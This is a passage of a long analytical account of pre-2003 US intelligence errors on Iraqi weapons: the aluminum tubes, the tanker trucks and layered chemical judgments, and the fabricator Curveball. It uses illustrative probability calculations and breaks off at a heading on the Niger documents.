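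DOE made the same mistake about other equipment. It rejected the tubes as evidence but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its program, partly because of the magnets and balancing machines. These also have civilian and non-nuclear military uses, and DOE conceded that it had no evidence that the magnets were meant for a nuclear program. The sources who reported the attempts to buy a magnet production line had linked it to Iraq's missiles.

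### The checks that nobody made

The agencies that argued the tubes were for centrifuges did not collect the most useful information, which was about rockets. They knew that Iraq had probably copied its Nasser 81 rocket from the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact dimensions and specifications to see whether the tubes could be meant for rockets. The CIA rejected the request in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. Neither the CIA nor the DIA obtained the specifications until well after the invasion.

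NGIC made a more basic mistake. It told the other agencies that the tubes' walls were too thick for a rocket motor, but its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, which DOE had published in August 2001. NGIC also called the tolerances excessive without knowing what tolerances the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets required. The analysts said they had not received DOE's report and had no access to the inspectors' information, but the WMD Commission replied that they could and should have looked harder. After the war, NGIC acknowledged to the Senate that light rockets of this type typically use 7075-T6 aluminum.

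NGIC's advice did a lot of damage because the CIA relied on it. Centrifuge analysts had no particular reason to know about rockets, so they deferred to the Army's specialists at NGIC and became more confident in their own conclusion. In a paper written shortly before the estimate, the CIA cited NGIC as the "national experts on conventional military systems". Readers would have thought that two groups of specialists had independently reached the same answer, but NGIC had not looked up the rocket in question.

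Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, a commentary published a week after the Senate's report, blames "sheer technical incompetence", including simple numerical mistakes. The WMD Commission puts more weight on the assumption that Iraq was rebuilding its program. Both explanations are needed. Incompetence explains NGIC's ignorance of the Nasser 81 fairly well, but the CIA rejected a competent suggestion from its own officer because it thought it already knew the answer.

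### What investigators found, and what remained odd

When UN inspectors returned, they made the comparison that the CIA had not. They obtained design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings, some during unannounced visits. Albright reports that Iraq had stored the old tubes outdoors without a protective coating and that most had corroded. Some 7,000 were still usable at the end of 2002, too few to keep rocket production going for a year. This explained both the new order and the request for a coating. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

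The Iraq Survey Group reached the same conclusion after the invasion, but it also reported facts that do not fit neatly:

- Drawings showed that Iraq's rocket program had often used tubes that fell short of the standards it was now demanding.
- In the months before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories for the same rocket, yet kept trying to buy precise ones abroad.
- About a year before the war, it considered making the rocket bodies from steel, but this would have required major changes to the design.
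- Someone asked a potential supplier for tubes 84 mm across, which would not have fitted the rocket and would have suited a centrifuge slightly better.

Iraq sought tubes more precise than its rockets seemed to need. The survey group blamed a badly run weapons industry and frightened engineers. The minister in charge demanded quick results, and the rockets were inaccurate. Engineers had no time to find out why, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that this would help. Some did it to look effective. The group found no clear sign that the inquiry about 84 mm tubes came from Iraq, which already had 500 tons of 120 mm aluminum shafts that would have been a better starting point for centrifuge rotors.

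This explanation is plausible, though it rests partly on interviews with Iraqis who had reasons to deny a nuclear program. An analyst in 2002 could not have known about the frightened engineers and might reasonably have found the tolerances puzzling. But the alloy and dimensions were on record before the agencies wrote the estimate, and they strongly favored rockets.

### The drones and the American maps

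The agencies took the same step with Iraq's drones, one of which they thought was probably meant to deliver biological agents. They added in the Key Judgments that the drones could threaten the United States if brought near or into the country. The other evidence was that an Iraqi network had tried to buy commercial route-planning software with a topographic database that "would be able to support targeting of the United States".

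Air Force intelligence disagreed, distinguishing what the drone could do from what it was for, which the majority had not done. It accepted that any such drone has an "inherent capability" to deliver chemical or biological agents, but the new drone's small size suggested that Iraq wanted it mainly for reconnaissance. A small aircraft that can carry a camera can also carry a small tank of such agents, so knowing what it can carry does not help an analyst decide which its owner intends to load.

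The software was even weaker evidence. Any drone operator can use route-planning software, and a commercial package may include maps the buyer doesn't need. To treat the purchase as a sign of a planned attack, analysts needed a reason to think Iraq specifically wanted the maps of the United States. They also had to assume that Iraq had a biological agent, a drone that could spray it and a way to get the drone within range of the United States. The Key Judgments give no evidence for the last assumption, only the condition "if brought close to, or into, the United States".

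By early 2003 the agencies had backed away from the suggestion that Iraq was preparing to use drones against the United States, but the CIA kept to its judgment about the tubes even after the inspectors had reported from Iraq. Its analysts eventually accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but by March 2005, two years after the invasion, the agency had not published a reassessment.

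## Chemical weapons: judgments stacked on one indicator

In December 2000 the US agencies saw no sign that Iraq had made chemical weapons on a large scale since the Gulf War, and they put its remaining stock at 100 metric tons or less. In the October 2002 estimate they wrote that Iraq was again producing mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX, and that it might have 500 tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the last year. The main new evidence was a series of satellite photographs of trucks. No agency dissented, although the agencies had argued for more than a year about the aluminum tubes.

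The WMD Commission considers it reasonable that analysts believed Iraq had hidden weapons and could still make chemical ones. In July 1998 UN inspectors found an Iraqi document indicating that Iraq had fired far fewer chemical munitions at Iran in the 1980s than analysts had thought, so more might be left. But analysts were wrong to conclude from the photographs that Iraq had resumed production.

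### What layering is

The Senate Intelligence Committee uses this case to illustrate "layering", which it defines as building an assessment mainly from earlier judgments, without substantial new intelligence. The committee considers the method legitimate and often useful, since analysts have to connect scattered reports. It becomes an error when they leave the uncertainty of the earlier judgments out of the later ones. Almost all analysis builds on earlier judgments, so the Los Angeles Times was too broad in calling layering itself a flawed methodology.

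Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that a convoy is carrying chemical shells and, if it is, an 80% chance that Iraq made them recently. The chance that both are true is 64%. An analyst who makes the layering error assumes the convoy is carrying the shells because a colleague has already called that likely, and reports that recent production is 80% likely. A reviewer who checks only the last step will find nothing wrong.

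### From tanker trucks to new production

The trucks the analysts noticed were "Samarra-type" tankers, modified Mitsubishi water trucks. In the 1980s they had escorted chemical shipments from Iraq's weapons complex at Samarra. UN inspections and Iraqi statements in 1991 confirmed that Iraq had used such a truck for chemical decontamination.

From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots, and at about 11 sites they noticed signs they associated with chemical weapons. The most important site was the Republican Guard barracks at Al Musayyib. A tanker stood in a small, secured storage area there while cargo trucks came and went, and someone later leveled the ground. The agencies were already suspicious of the barracks because Iraqi officials had tried to stall UN inspectors there in 1997.

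The WMD Commission reconstructs the reasoning in four steps. The table adds a way in which each could fail.

| Step | Judgment | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Samarra-type tankers are present at suspect weapons sites | At one depot analysts had only a tanker that "could have" served for decontamination |
| 2 | The tankers show that Iraq is handling chemical weapons there | The tankers may be carrying water or standing by in case of fire |
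| 3 | There is so much of this activity that Iraqi forces must already have chemical weapons | Satellites may be photographing the depots more often |
| 4 | Iraq must therefore have restarted production within the past year | Iraq may be moving old munitions |

Some of the uncertainty was lost when imagery analysts passed their work to chemical weapons analysts. The imagery analysts thought that some of the trucks were *possibly* moving chemical munitions. The chemical weapons analysts concluded from the number of these possible shipments that Iraq was moving significant volumes. But the number was weak evidence, because if the imagery analysts had misunderstood what the tankers were for, they had probably made the same mistake at every depot.

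Iraq might have been moving old stock, but analysts judged the activity "far too great" for what was left of its earlier weapons and concluded that it must have made more. They could measure the activity only by counting shipments they had already classified as chemical, so every convoy they mistook for a chemical shipment made Iraq's arsenal look larger and added to the apparent evidence of new production.

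The agencies also made the conclusion sound more precise than it was by naming four agents, as if somebody had observed production or obtained samples. The Senate committee found that analysts had chosen the four because Iraq had made them before and, the analysts believed, still could.

### What else the tankers could have been doing

Ordinary ammunition can burn or explode, so a depot needs water and firefighting equipment. An analyst at the State Department's INR told the Senate committee that the same vehicle could be a water truck for fire safety, and that conventional munitions carry some of the same hazards as chemical ones. A DIA analyst said that the chemical program had used this vehicle before 1991, but that nobody knew whether it still did.

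To interpret a tanker's presence at a depot, analysts needed to know how often such tankers accompanied ordinary ammunition. They knew Iraq was moving a lot of ordinary ammunition, because they classified most of the munitions traffic in the spring and summer of 2002 as conventional. Suppose, for illustration, that one shipment in ten is chemical and that a tanker accompanies 90% of chemical shipments. If a tanker also accompanies 60% of ordinary shipments, seeing one raises the chance that a shipment is chemical from 10% to only 14%. If it accompanies just 5% of them, the chance rises to 67%. Analysts could learn something about the 90% from the truck's history at Samarra, but not whether the other figure was closer to 60% or 5%.

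The other signs were also ambiguous. Analysts thought the security arrangements at some sites pointed to the Special Republican Guard, which they believed protected parts of Iraq's weapons programs. After the war, at least one Iraqi source said the activity came from people doing miscellaneous jobs at the depot and had nothing to do with that force. The imagery report on Al Musayyib noted that grading the ground is a common way to prevent fires at ammunition depots, though it could also hide traces of chemical weapons.

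Secretary of State Colin Powell left out the harmless explanation when he presented Al Musayyib to the UN Security Council in February 2003. He said Iraq had graded the site to conceal evidence of years of chemical weapons activity. He also said Iraq had moved chemical weapons through the site for at least three years, although the photographs showed possible shipments only in the spring of 2002. Powell said a human source had confirmed that chemical weapons were moved there at the time of the photographs, but the report given to the Senate committee described movements between August and November.

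In June 2004 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images, re-examined the photographs of Al Musayyib, this time with the Iraq Survey Group's inspections and interviews with the site's former commanders. Its analysts concluded that the photographs showed conventional maintenance and logistics. The survey group looked into 11 sites and inspected in depth the two that had seemed most suspicious before the war. It found no chemical munitions at either site, and it found plausible alternative explanations for the truck traffic.

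The new reading relied partly on the commanders' accounts, and they had reason to deny everything. NGA could neither confirm nor rule out harmless explanations for some of the other signs. But the survey group recovered only 53 chemical munitions in Iraq and concluded that all dated from before 1991. These findings fit the commanders' account much better than they fit a year of new production. NGA cautions that images alone can neither prove nor disprove a link to chemical weapons, and the analysts in 2002 had little other evidence.

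### How the stockpile estimate grew

In April 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq had 10 to 100 tons of chemical agents and enough unaccounted-for precursors, the chemicals from which agents are made, to produce another 200 tons. Nobody had seen this stockpile, and the agencies worked mainly from gaps in Iraq's accounts. According to the Senate committee, more than 1,500 tons of precursors and more than 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent were unaccounted for.

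Such a gap shows that records and recollections do not match. Iraq might still have had the material, or it might have destroyed it without keeping records, lost it during the war or miscounted it. The survey group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991.

In October 2002 the agencies raised their estimate from at most 100 tons to at least 100 and possibly 500. Under the old figures, Iraq could have had no more than 300 tons, even if it held the full 100 and turned all the missing precursors into another 200. The agencies explained the 500 in a footnote. They believed that in some scenarios Iraq could make much more than 100 tons, and they set the limit at 500 because Iraq had few ways to deliver the agents and had held about that much in the Gulf War, eleven years earlier. The new maximum was thus a guess about how much Iraq could make and use.

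The trucks led the agencies to raise their stockpile estimate in 2002. Analysts told the Senate committee that if Iraq was moving chemical weapons in the spring, it must have made them recently, and so the stockpile must have grown. They had no direct report of any increase. They used the same photographs to conclude that Iraq was producing chemical agents, that its stockpile was larger, and that much of the stockpile was new. A policymaker could easily have taken these for separate findings that confirmed one another.

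An INR analyst thought the agencies had calculated the upper limit "very poorly". He did not dissent, because he considered 100 tons a reasonable and long-standing figure and "up to" 500 at least plausible. The DIA thought the wording expressed enough uncertainty. The footnote gave a fair idea of how the agencies had arrived at the numbers, but nothing in the Key Judgments directed readers to it.

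The agencies soon dropped the figure's remaining qualifications, "probably" and "possibly", without learning anything more about how much Iraq had. In November 2002 the National Intelligence Council wrote that the agencies had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of the stockpile. In another estimate, published in January 2003, the agencies stated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of "weaponized bulk agent".

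### More photographs, more trucks

Analysts believed that activity at the depots had increased from March 2002 onward. That same month, the United States began photographing Baghdad and suspected weapons sites more often. Until 2000, its satellites and aircraft had mainly supported the patrols of Iraq's no-fly zones. A study in June 2000 recommended paying more attention to Iraq's weapons programs, and image collection for that purpose more than doubled in 2001 and 2002.

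If a tanker is at a depot one day in ten, 10 photographs taken on different days will show it about once, and 40 photographs about four times. Someone who counts sightings will see a fourfold increase even though the Iraqis have changed nothing. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the sightings by the number of photographs, but only if they have photographs from both periods. These numbers are illustrative.

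| Depot | Before March 2002 | After March 2002 | What the photographs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed regularly in both periods | 1 tanker in 10 photographs | 4 in 40 | No change: 10% in both periods |
| Photographed regularly in both periods | 1 tanker in 10 photographs | 12 in 40 | An increase, from 10% to 30% |
| Not photographed before March | No photographs | 4 in 40 | Tankers are there now; the earlier rate is unknown |

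Al Musayyib most resembled the depot in the last row. NGA told the WMD Commission that nobody had photographed the site regularly before March 2002, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. Seeing no tankers there in 2001 was very weak evidence that none were there if hardly anyone had looked. The photographs could show that the site was busy in the spring of 2002, but not that activity had increased.

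The CIA's analysts reasonably objected to the commission in March 2005 that the rise in activity in spring 2002 could not have been solely a result of more satellite pictures, because activity fell late that year even though satellites were taking more of them. The decline does suggest that the level of activity really varied. But it doesn't show how busy the depots were before March 2002, and it fits ordinary ammunition as well as chemical shells. In May 2002 the National Intelligence Council had itself described the unusual truck traffic as preparation for an expected American attack, which would involve moving ammunition.

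The commission says that the apparent increase "may have been due, at least in part" to additional photographs, and it blames poor communication between analysts and the people who direct the satellites. The Senate committee heard conflicting accounts. One analyst who had worked on the June 2000 study said that weapons analysts regularly attended the collectors' meetings and had constant feedback about whether they were seeing more activity or merely more reporting. But two CIA regional analysts said they had not noticed any increase in collection. The information was apparently available but did not reach all the analysts who were counting trucks.

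### The evidence outside the chain

Other good evidence could have supported the agencies' judgment about production even if they were wrong about the trucks. They had seven reports that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents, but in 2002 analysts did not consider any of them highly reliable. The analysts told the Senate committee that they had based their judgment largely on the photographs.

One source, an Iraqi chemist who had defected, said that Iraq wanted a single weapon combining nuclear, chemical and biological effects. Analysts recognized this as absurd because a nuclear explosion would destroy the other agents. He also said that Iraq had made tons of VX in mobile laboratories, which were almost certainly too small for that. Analysts discarded these claims but kept his report that Iraq had found a way to stabilize VX, and they rated him "moderately credible". The CIA later withdrew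 his reports as fabrications.

Another source said Iraq could use a castor oil factory to make sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans can yield ricin but not sarin, and they took the report to mean that the factory could make both. An informant without technical training can confuse two poisons, so reinterpreting a report this way is sometimes justified. But here the analysts relied on their belief that Iraq was making chemical weapons to reinterpret the report, then used it as evidence for that belief.

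The agencies treated Iraq's chemical industry much the same way. Iraq had rebuilt a chlorine plant at Fallujah II, and the agencies calculated that its other plants and permitted imports already covered its civilian needs. They wrote that Iraq was expanding the industry "primarily" to support chemical weapons. The DIA proposed deleting "primarily" but did not think the word important enough for a dissent, and a CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that he and his colleagues did not believe it. After the war, investigators found a nationwide shortage of chlorine and plants with corroded equipment.

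A former CIA chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence", meaning that colleagues were surer about chemical weapons because they were sure about biological ones. Some had doubted that Iraq had significant chemical stocks until they read that it was hiding mobile biological plants, a claim that came almost entirely from one defector. It was reasonable to think that a government hiding one banned program was more likely to be hiding another. But the biological reports were not evidence of what was in the trucks, and analysts who relied on them should also have taken into account the doubts about their source.

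### What four probable steps add up to

The chance that a whole chain of reasoning is correct is the chance that its first step is correct, multiplied by the chance of each later step if all the steps before it are correct. Suppose that each of the four steps from the tankers to new production has an 80% chance. The agencies published no such figures, and these are purely illustrative. The result is:

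0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Four steps that are each likely can therefore lead to a conclusion that is more likely wrong than right. If each step is 90% likely, the conclusion is 66% likely, and if each is 70% likely, it is only 24% likely. For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each step would have to be about 97% likely. An analyst would need very good evidence to be that sure of why a water tanker is at an ammunition depot.

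The 41% is the chance that this particular argument is right all the way through. The chance that Iraq was producing chemical weapons could be higher, because it might have been doing so even if the tankers were there to put out fires. Suppose that a separate line of evidence, perhaps from human sources, also has a 41% chance of being right. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is right is:

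1 − (0.59 × 0.59) = 0.65

This gain explains why analysts look for different kinds of evidence. But the calculation fails when both arguments depend on the same assumption. Analysts already believed that Iraq had kept a hidden chemical program, and they interpreted the tankers, the chemist's story and the chlorine plant in light of that belief. If they took the belief for granted when estimating all the probabilities above, and it actually had a 70% chance of being true, the figures have to be multiplied by 0.7. The argument from the trucks then falls from 41% to 29%, and the two arguments together fall from 65% to 46%.

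Even ten or twenty such arguments could not raise the probability above 70%, because if there was no chemical program, there was no production and all of them would be wrong. To raise it further, the agencies needed evidence on whether the program existed, which they had not tried to collect.

A fair summary of a result like 46% would be that Iraq may have resumed production. The DIA had been more candid in a September 2002 paper. It wrote that there was "no reliable information on whether Iraq is producing and stockpiling chemical weapons", although it thought Iraq had probably resumed some production. The next month it joined the other agencies in assessing that Iraq had begun producing all four agents.

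## Biological weapons: one source counted as many

The biological judgments that had made some analysts more confident about chemical weapons depended mainly on one source. The agencies had previously written that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in the October 2002 estimate they wrote that it had them and that most parts of the program were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. According to the WMD Commission, the main reason for the change was a claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Nearly everything the agencies had heard about the plants came from Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum in Germany and had invented his story.

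### Reports, sources and independent sources

A report is a single document that a collecting agency sends to analysts. A source is the person or thing the information comes from, and one source can supply information for a hundred reports. Sources are independent if an error in one does not make an error in the others more likely. A report from a defector and a magazine article that quotes him are two documents from one source. Two defectors who learned the same story from the same exile group are two sources, but they are not independent, because if the story is false they are both wrong.

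The agencies had about 100 reports from Curveball on the mobile plants, and one from each of three other people. By the commission's count, the DIA sent out 95 Curveball reports and the CIA sent out five before the estimate, while the Senate Intelligence Committee received 112 from his interviews.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What he reported | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Seven mobile production units, one of them active by 1997 | He was a fabricator; the agencies withdrew his reports in 2004 |
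| An Iraqi asylum seeker ("the second source") | 1, in June 2001 | Production facilities on trailers at an armaments factory | He took it back in October 2003 |
| A defector linked to an exile group ("the INC source") | 1, in March 2002 | Mobile laboratories for research | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| "The fourth source" | 1 | Fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The information did not come directly from him |

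### From Germany to Washington

Curveball told his story to a foreign intelligence service that the commission does not name. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies it as Germany's. The Germans passed his account to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the DIA that collects information from people. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that service distributed his reports to analysts across the government. He spoke English and Arabic, his interviewers translated his words into their own language, and American officers then translated them into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that the translation had caused some misunderstandings.

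The Germans would not let Americans question Curveball. They said he spoke no English, disliked Americans and would refuse to talk to them. Only one American official, a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA, met him before the war. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several coworkers, and in May 2000 the officer met him to check for signs of exposure to a biological agent or vaccination against one. The result was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a bad hangover. The CIA could not interview him until March 2004, so the agencies had no direct access to their most important source while they were writing the estimate.

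The officers who collect a source's information normally vet him by trying to establish who he is, whether he had the access he claims, what he wants and whether anyone else controls him. Analysts can check only his story, by asking whether it is consistent, technically plausible and the sort of thing he could have known. Defense HUMINT did not try to vet this source. Its officials told the commission that they were merely a "conduit" and that a source counted as validated if the analysts believed him. The analysts believed this source because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound, although nobody in the US government had established that he had worked where he said he did.

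Defense HUMINT replied that it could not validate a man it was not allowed to meet. The Germans guarded him so closely that when the head of their service finally agreed to give the CIA access, several of his senior officers threatened to resign. The Senate committee criticized Defense HUMINT for not demanding access. The commission thought it unrealistic to expect Defense HUMINT to make that demand, and said the heads of the intelligence agencies should have pressed harder. But the commission did not accept that lack of access excused the lack of vetting, since CIA officers routinely try to assess sources whom only a foreign service can meet.

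It is still unclear what Curveball claimed. Drogin and Goetz, writing for the Los Angeles Times, interviewed five senior German intelligence officials, who said they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have produced biological weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. The officials had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. The American record is inconsistent. In December 2003 the Defense HUMINT officer responsible for the reports told the Senate committee in writing that Curveball had never claimed his project made biological agents. His service retracted this a month later, and the officer said he had misread some reports in his haste. The commission cites a report in which Curveball described an accident during a production run in 1998. His interview transcripts might have settled this, but according to the National Security Archive the Germans refused to let the CIA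 see them.

### The other three sources

The second source was weak even before he changed his story. In a February 2003 e-mail, the officer who had met Curveball pointed out that nobody had evaluated the second source's reliability or his reporting, and added that "we sure didn't give much credence to this report when it came out." In October 2003 the second source said the factory had never had equipment for making biological weapons, but the DIA still did not withdraw his report.

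Washington representatives of the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein, brought the third man to the DIA in February 2002. The DIA officer who interviewed him thought he was embellishing and that someone had coached him. But the report the DIA sent out left out these suspicions and described him as "considered reliable". The report was about laboratories for research of an unknown kind, so even if true, it would not have confirmed that Iraq was producing agents in mobile plants.

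By April the DIA had broken off contact with him. In May it issued a fabrication notice, a warning to other agencies that a source has made things up. It did not recall the report or attach the notice to the electronic copy, so the report stayed in analysts' databases unmarked. To avoid using it, an analyst had to remember the notice and recognize which report it concerned, which the text did not always make clear. The agencies began using his information again in July and included it in the October estimate. The commission found that the estimate's source notes cite a Vanity Fair article that had quoted the same man as an unnamed defector, so a reader who checked the note would have found what looked like another source.

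The commission says little about the fourth source in its public report. Tenet told Congress that this man corroborated Curveball, but the CIA later discovered that the information attributed to him had come from someone else. The agencies therefore could not have known whether the real source was independent of Curveball.

The analysts had one piece of evidence that did not depend on any defector. In late 1995 UN inspectors obtained handwritten notes, on the letterhead of Iraq's military industry, that mentioned mobile fermentation. The notes were a good reason to take Curveball seriously, but they indicated only that Iraq had considered mobile plants, not that it had built any.

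After the war the CIA looked for evidence that the INC had told Curveball what to say and found none. His story probably agreed with the INC source's because both men wanted something from Western governments, and those governments were asking about hidden Iraqi weapons.

### "Multiple sources" and "credible"

In December 2000 the agencies told the National Security Council that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested large-scale production of biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In September 2002 Tenet told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units. In the estimate a few days later, the agencies cited "multiple" sources for the units. Since December 2000 they had received more reports from the same source, Curveball, and at most three from anyone else, one of them from a known fabricator.

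"Multiple sources" was literally true, but readers could not tell from it that one man, Curveball, had supplied nearly all the information. An INR analyst told the Senate committee that without him "you probably could only honestly say that Iraq would be motivated" to have mobile plants and was trying to buy parts for them. The analyst also said that American specialists already expected biological weapons programs everywhere to move from large fixed factories to small mobile ones. Curveball's story fitted this expectation, which the analyst called "kind of like a built-in bias".

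The agencies also described Curveball in the estimate as a defector they had "deemed credible". The commission concluded that the agencies apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. Most readers would have taken this to mean that the agencies had checked the man and trusted him. They could not have guessed that no American had questioned him about the plants, or that his handlers found him hard to control.

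CIA analysts also called the story credible because American contractors had replicated the plant he described, and a CIA memorandum summed up the result as "it works". The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* notes that nobody has explained what the replication involved. Even a full working copy would have shown only that someone could make biological agents in such a plant, and a chemical engineer could design a workable plant that his government never built.

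### The wall at Djerf al-Naddaf

Curveball said he had worked at a site east of Baghdad that analysts identified as Djerf al-Naddaf. In 2001, at the Germans' request, he built a model of it and drew sketches that showed trailers driving in and out of the buildings. That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the trailers' route.

Analysts set the wall aside because it did not fit the rest of Curveball's account, which they found plausible. Their one piece of evidence was information from 1998 indicating that the Iraqis had broken through part of the wall and rebuilt it. Most analysts concluded that the wall was temporary, and some speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive satellites. On February 9, 2003, UN inspectors visited the site and found that the wall was permanent, solid and six feet high. According to the images, it had been there since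 May 1997. Curveball's ignorance of it strongly suggested that he had not been at the site since it was built.

Meanwhile, the analysts counted weaker evidence in his favor. He had said the mobile plants were kept at several agricultural sites, and satellite images showed buildings where he said they were, but anyone who had visited the sites could have described the buildings. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that the match had looked like corroboration, but that the images showed no sign of the plants.

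The warnings about his character were vaguer. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that parts of his behavior were typical of fabricators. The CIA's biological weapons analysts saw these messages and kept their confidence in him. Analysts at other agencies did not see the operational reports. The Senate committee concluded that the CIA had withheld important information about his reliability from people who needed it.

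### What a hundred reports are worth

Suppose that an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that Iraq has mobile plants and that it has none. Suppose also that a source has a 70% chance of being honest and well informed. An honest, informed source reports plants only if they exist, and any other source reports them regardless. These numbers are illustrative. If there are plants, the source is certain to report them. If there are none, he reports them only if he belongs to the unreliable 30%. After one report, the probability that Iraq has plants is:

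0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.77

A second report from the same man changes nothing. If he invented the plants, he will go on describing them, so the chance of getting 100 reports when there are no plants is still 30%, and the probability stays at 0.77. A second independent source does make a difference, because now both men must be unreliable for the claim to be false. With k independent sources, the probability is:

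0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3^k)

The number of reports does not appear in the formula.

| Evidence | Independent sources | Probability of mobile plants (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report from one source | 1 | 0.77 |
| 100 reports from one source | 1 | 0.77 |
| 1 report from each of two sources | 2 | 0.92 |
| 1 report from each of three sources | 3 | 0.97 |
| 1 report from each of four sources | 4 | 0.99 |

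The agencies cited four people, so a reader who took "multiple sources" at face value might have arrived at 0.99. Without the known fabricator there were three, which still seems to justify 0.97. But an asylum seeker whom nobody had evaluated and a man who was only passing on information did not deserve a 70% rating. If each had a 20% chance of being honest and informed, and both were independent of Curveball, the result is:

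0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.84

At that level the agencies could have written that Iraq probably had mobile plants.

The calculation assumes that a source is either reliable or unreliable throughout, and that each source's reliability is independent of the others'. It also assumes that analysts would have given a denial as much weight as a confirmation. In fact, they presumed that anyone who denied the programs was lying or ignorant, so even 0.84 is too high.

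The least realistic assumption is that the reports contain nothing anyone can check. A man who gives 100 detailed reports has many chances to make a mistake, and an analyst can reasonably trust him more if he makes none. How much more depends on how easily a fabricator could have got the same details right. Suppose an honest source always passes a check. If a fabricator would pass it 90% of the time, as he might when describing buildings he has seen, passing raises the probability that the plants existed only from 0.77 to 0.78. If a fabricator would pass 20% of the time, it rises to 0.93.

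The same reasoning applies to a failed check. Suppose satellite images would contradict an honest source's account 10% of the time, because someone misread the images or the site had changed, and a fabricator's account 50% of the time. The wall then lowers the probability from 0.77 to 0.59. It should have mattered far more than the buildings, though it would not have proved that Curveball was lying.

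### How the doubts faded on the way up

Some officers in the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which handles human sources, did doubt Curveball. They worked in the division responsible for relations with the Germans. In late September or early October 2002, the division chief had lunch with a German representative and asked for access to Curveball. By the chief's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the German service would publicly deny saying so. The chief says he passed this on to his superiors, his staff and WINPAC. He thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence for the plants.

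In December the matter reached an executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. At a heated meeting on December 19, the head of the division's regional group argued against relying on Curveball. She said nobody had vetted him, his information had improved suspiciously over time, and he had become less forthcoming once he had the right to stay in Germany. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reporting was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by the fourth source. The assistant sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case.

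| Date | Message | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Late September or early October 2002 | German representative to the division chief, over lunch | Curveball is "crazy" and may be a fabricator (division chief's account) |
| December 19 | Group chief to senior operations officers, by e-mail | He was "embellishing, a bit"; the CIA has been unable to vet him |
| December 20 | Assistant's draft memorandum, for briefing McLaughlin | The agencies judged him credible after an "exhaustive review"; "legitimate questions" remain |
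| February 3, 2003 | Division chief to the assistant, by e-mail | The Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information" |
| February 5 | Powell to the UN Security Council | No doubts |

The commission found that the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing and as the issue rose". However, the February 3 e-mail was blunter than the December memorandum, though it still did not contain the word "fabricator".

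The officials disagree about what happened next. The group chief says that she and the division chief took their concerns to James Pavitt, the head of the directorate, and that he told her such judgments were for analysts to make. Pavitt recalls no such meeting but says he would have agreed with that answer. The division chief says he struck Curveball's material from a draft of Powell's speech and told McLaughlin that the man might be a fabricator. McLaughlin remembers neither the conversation nor the deletions, and says he would never have let Powell use the information if he had known. The division chief says he also mentioned problems with the German reporting when Tenet called him the night before the speech. Tenet confirms the call but says they did not discuss Curveball.

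No document settles these disputes, but some evidence supports the division chief's account. The group chief and Pavitt both remember him telling them around that time about the conversation with McLaughlin. Another officer remembers the division chief saying that the Germans thought Curveball was a "flake". This officer says he e-mailed the concerns to one of McLaughlin's aides, who does not recall the message. The commission was confident that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but less sure that he had heard the details. It found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts to Powell.

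This could happen without anyone suppressing the doubts. Defense HUMINT left the checking to analysts, and the division chief assumed that the analysts had other sources. In January or February, McLaughlin took his questions about Curveball to the WINPAC analyst whose judgment the operations officers were disputing, and she assured him that the reporting was sound. When she read in the draft memorandum that the Germans might be losing confidence in Curveball, she asked why the operations side had not shared this with her.

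In his speech, Powell called the mobile plants "one of the most worrisome things" in the intelligence file, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*. He cited four human sources for them, including the INC source. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended the meetings to review the speech but did not realize that it used information from the INC source.

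The case for the plants collapsed within a year. In the spring of 2003 coalition forces found two trailers. Curveball was shown photographs and said that some parts resembled those in the plants he had described. Analysts were relying on him to identify the trailers that were supposed to corroborate his account. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. CIA analysts in Iraq learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the program began, and travel records placed him outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident in 1998. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

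### The Niger documents

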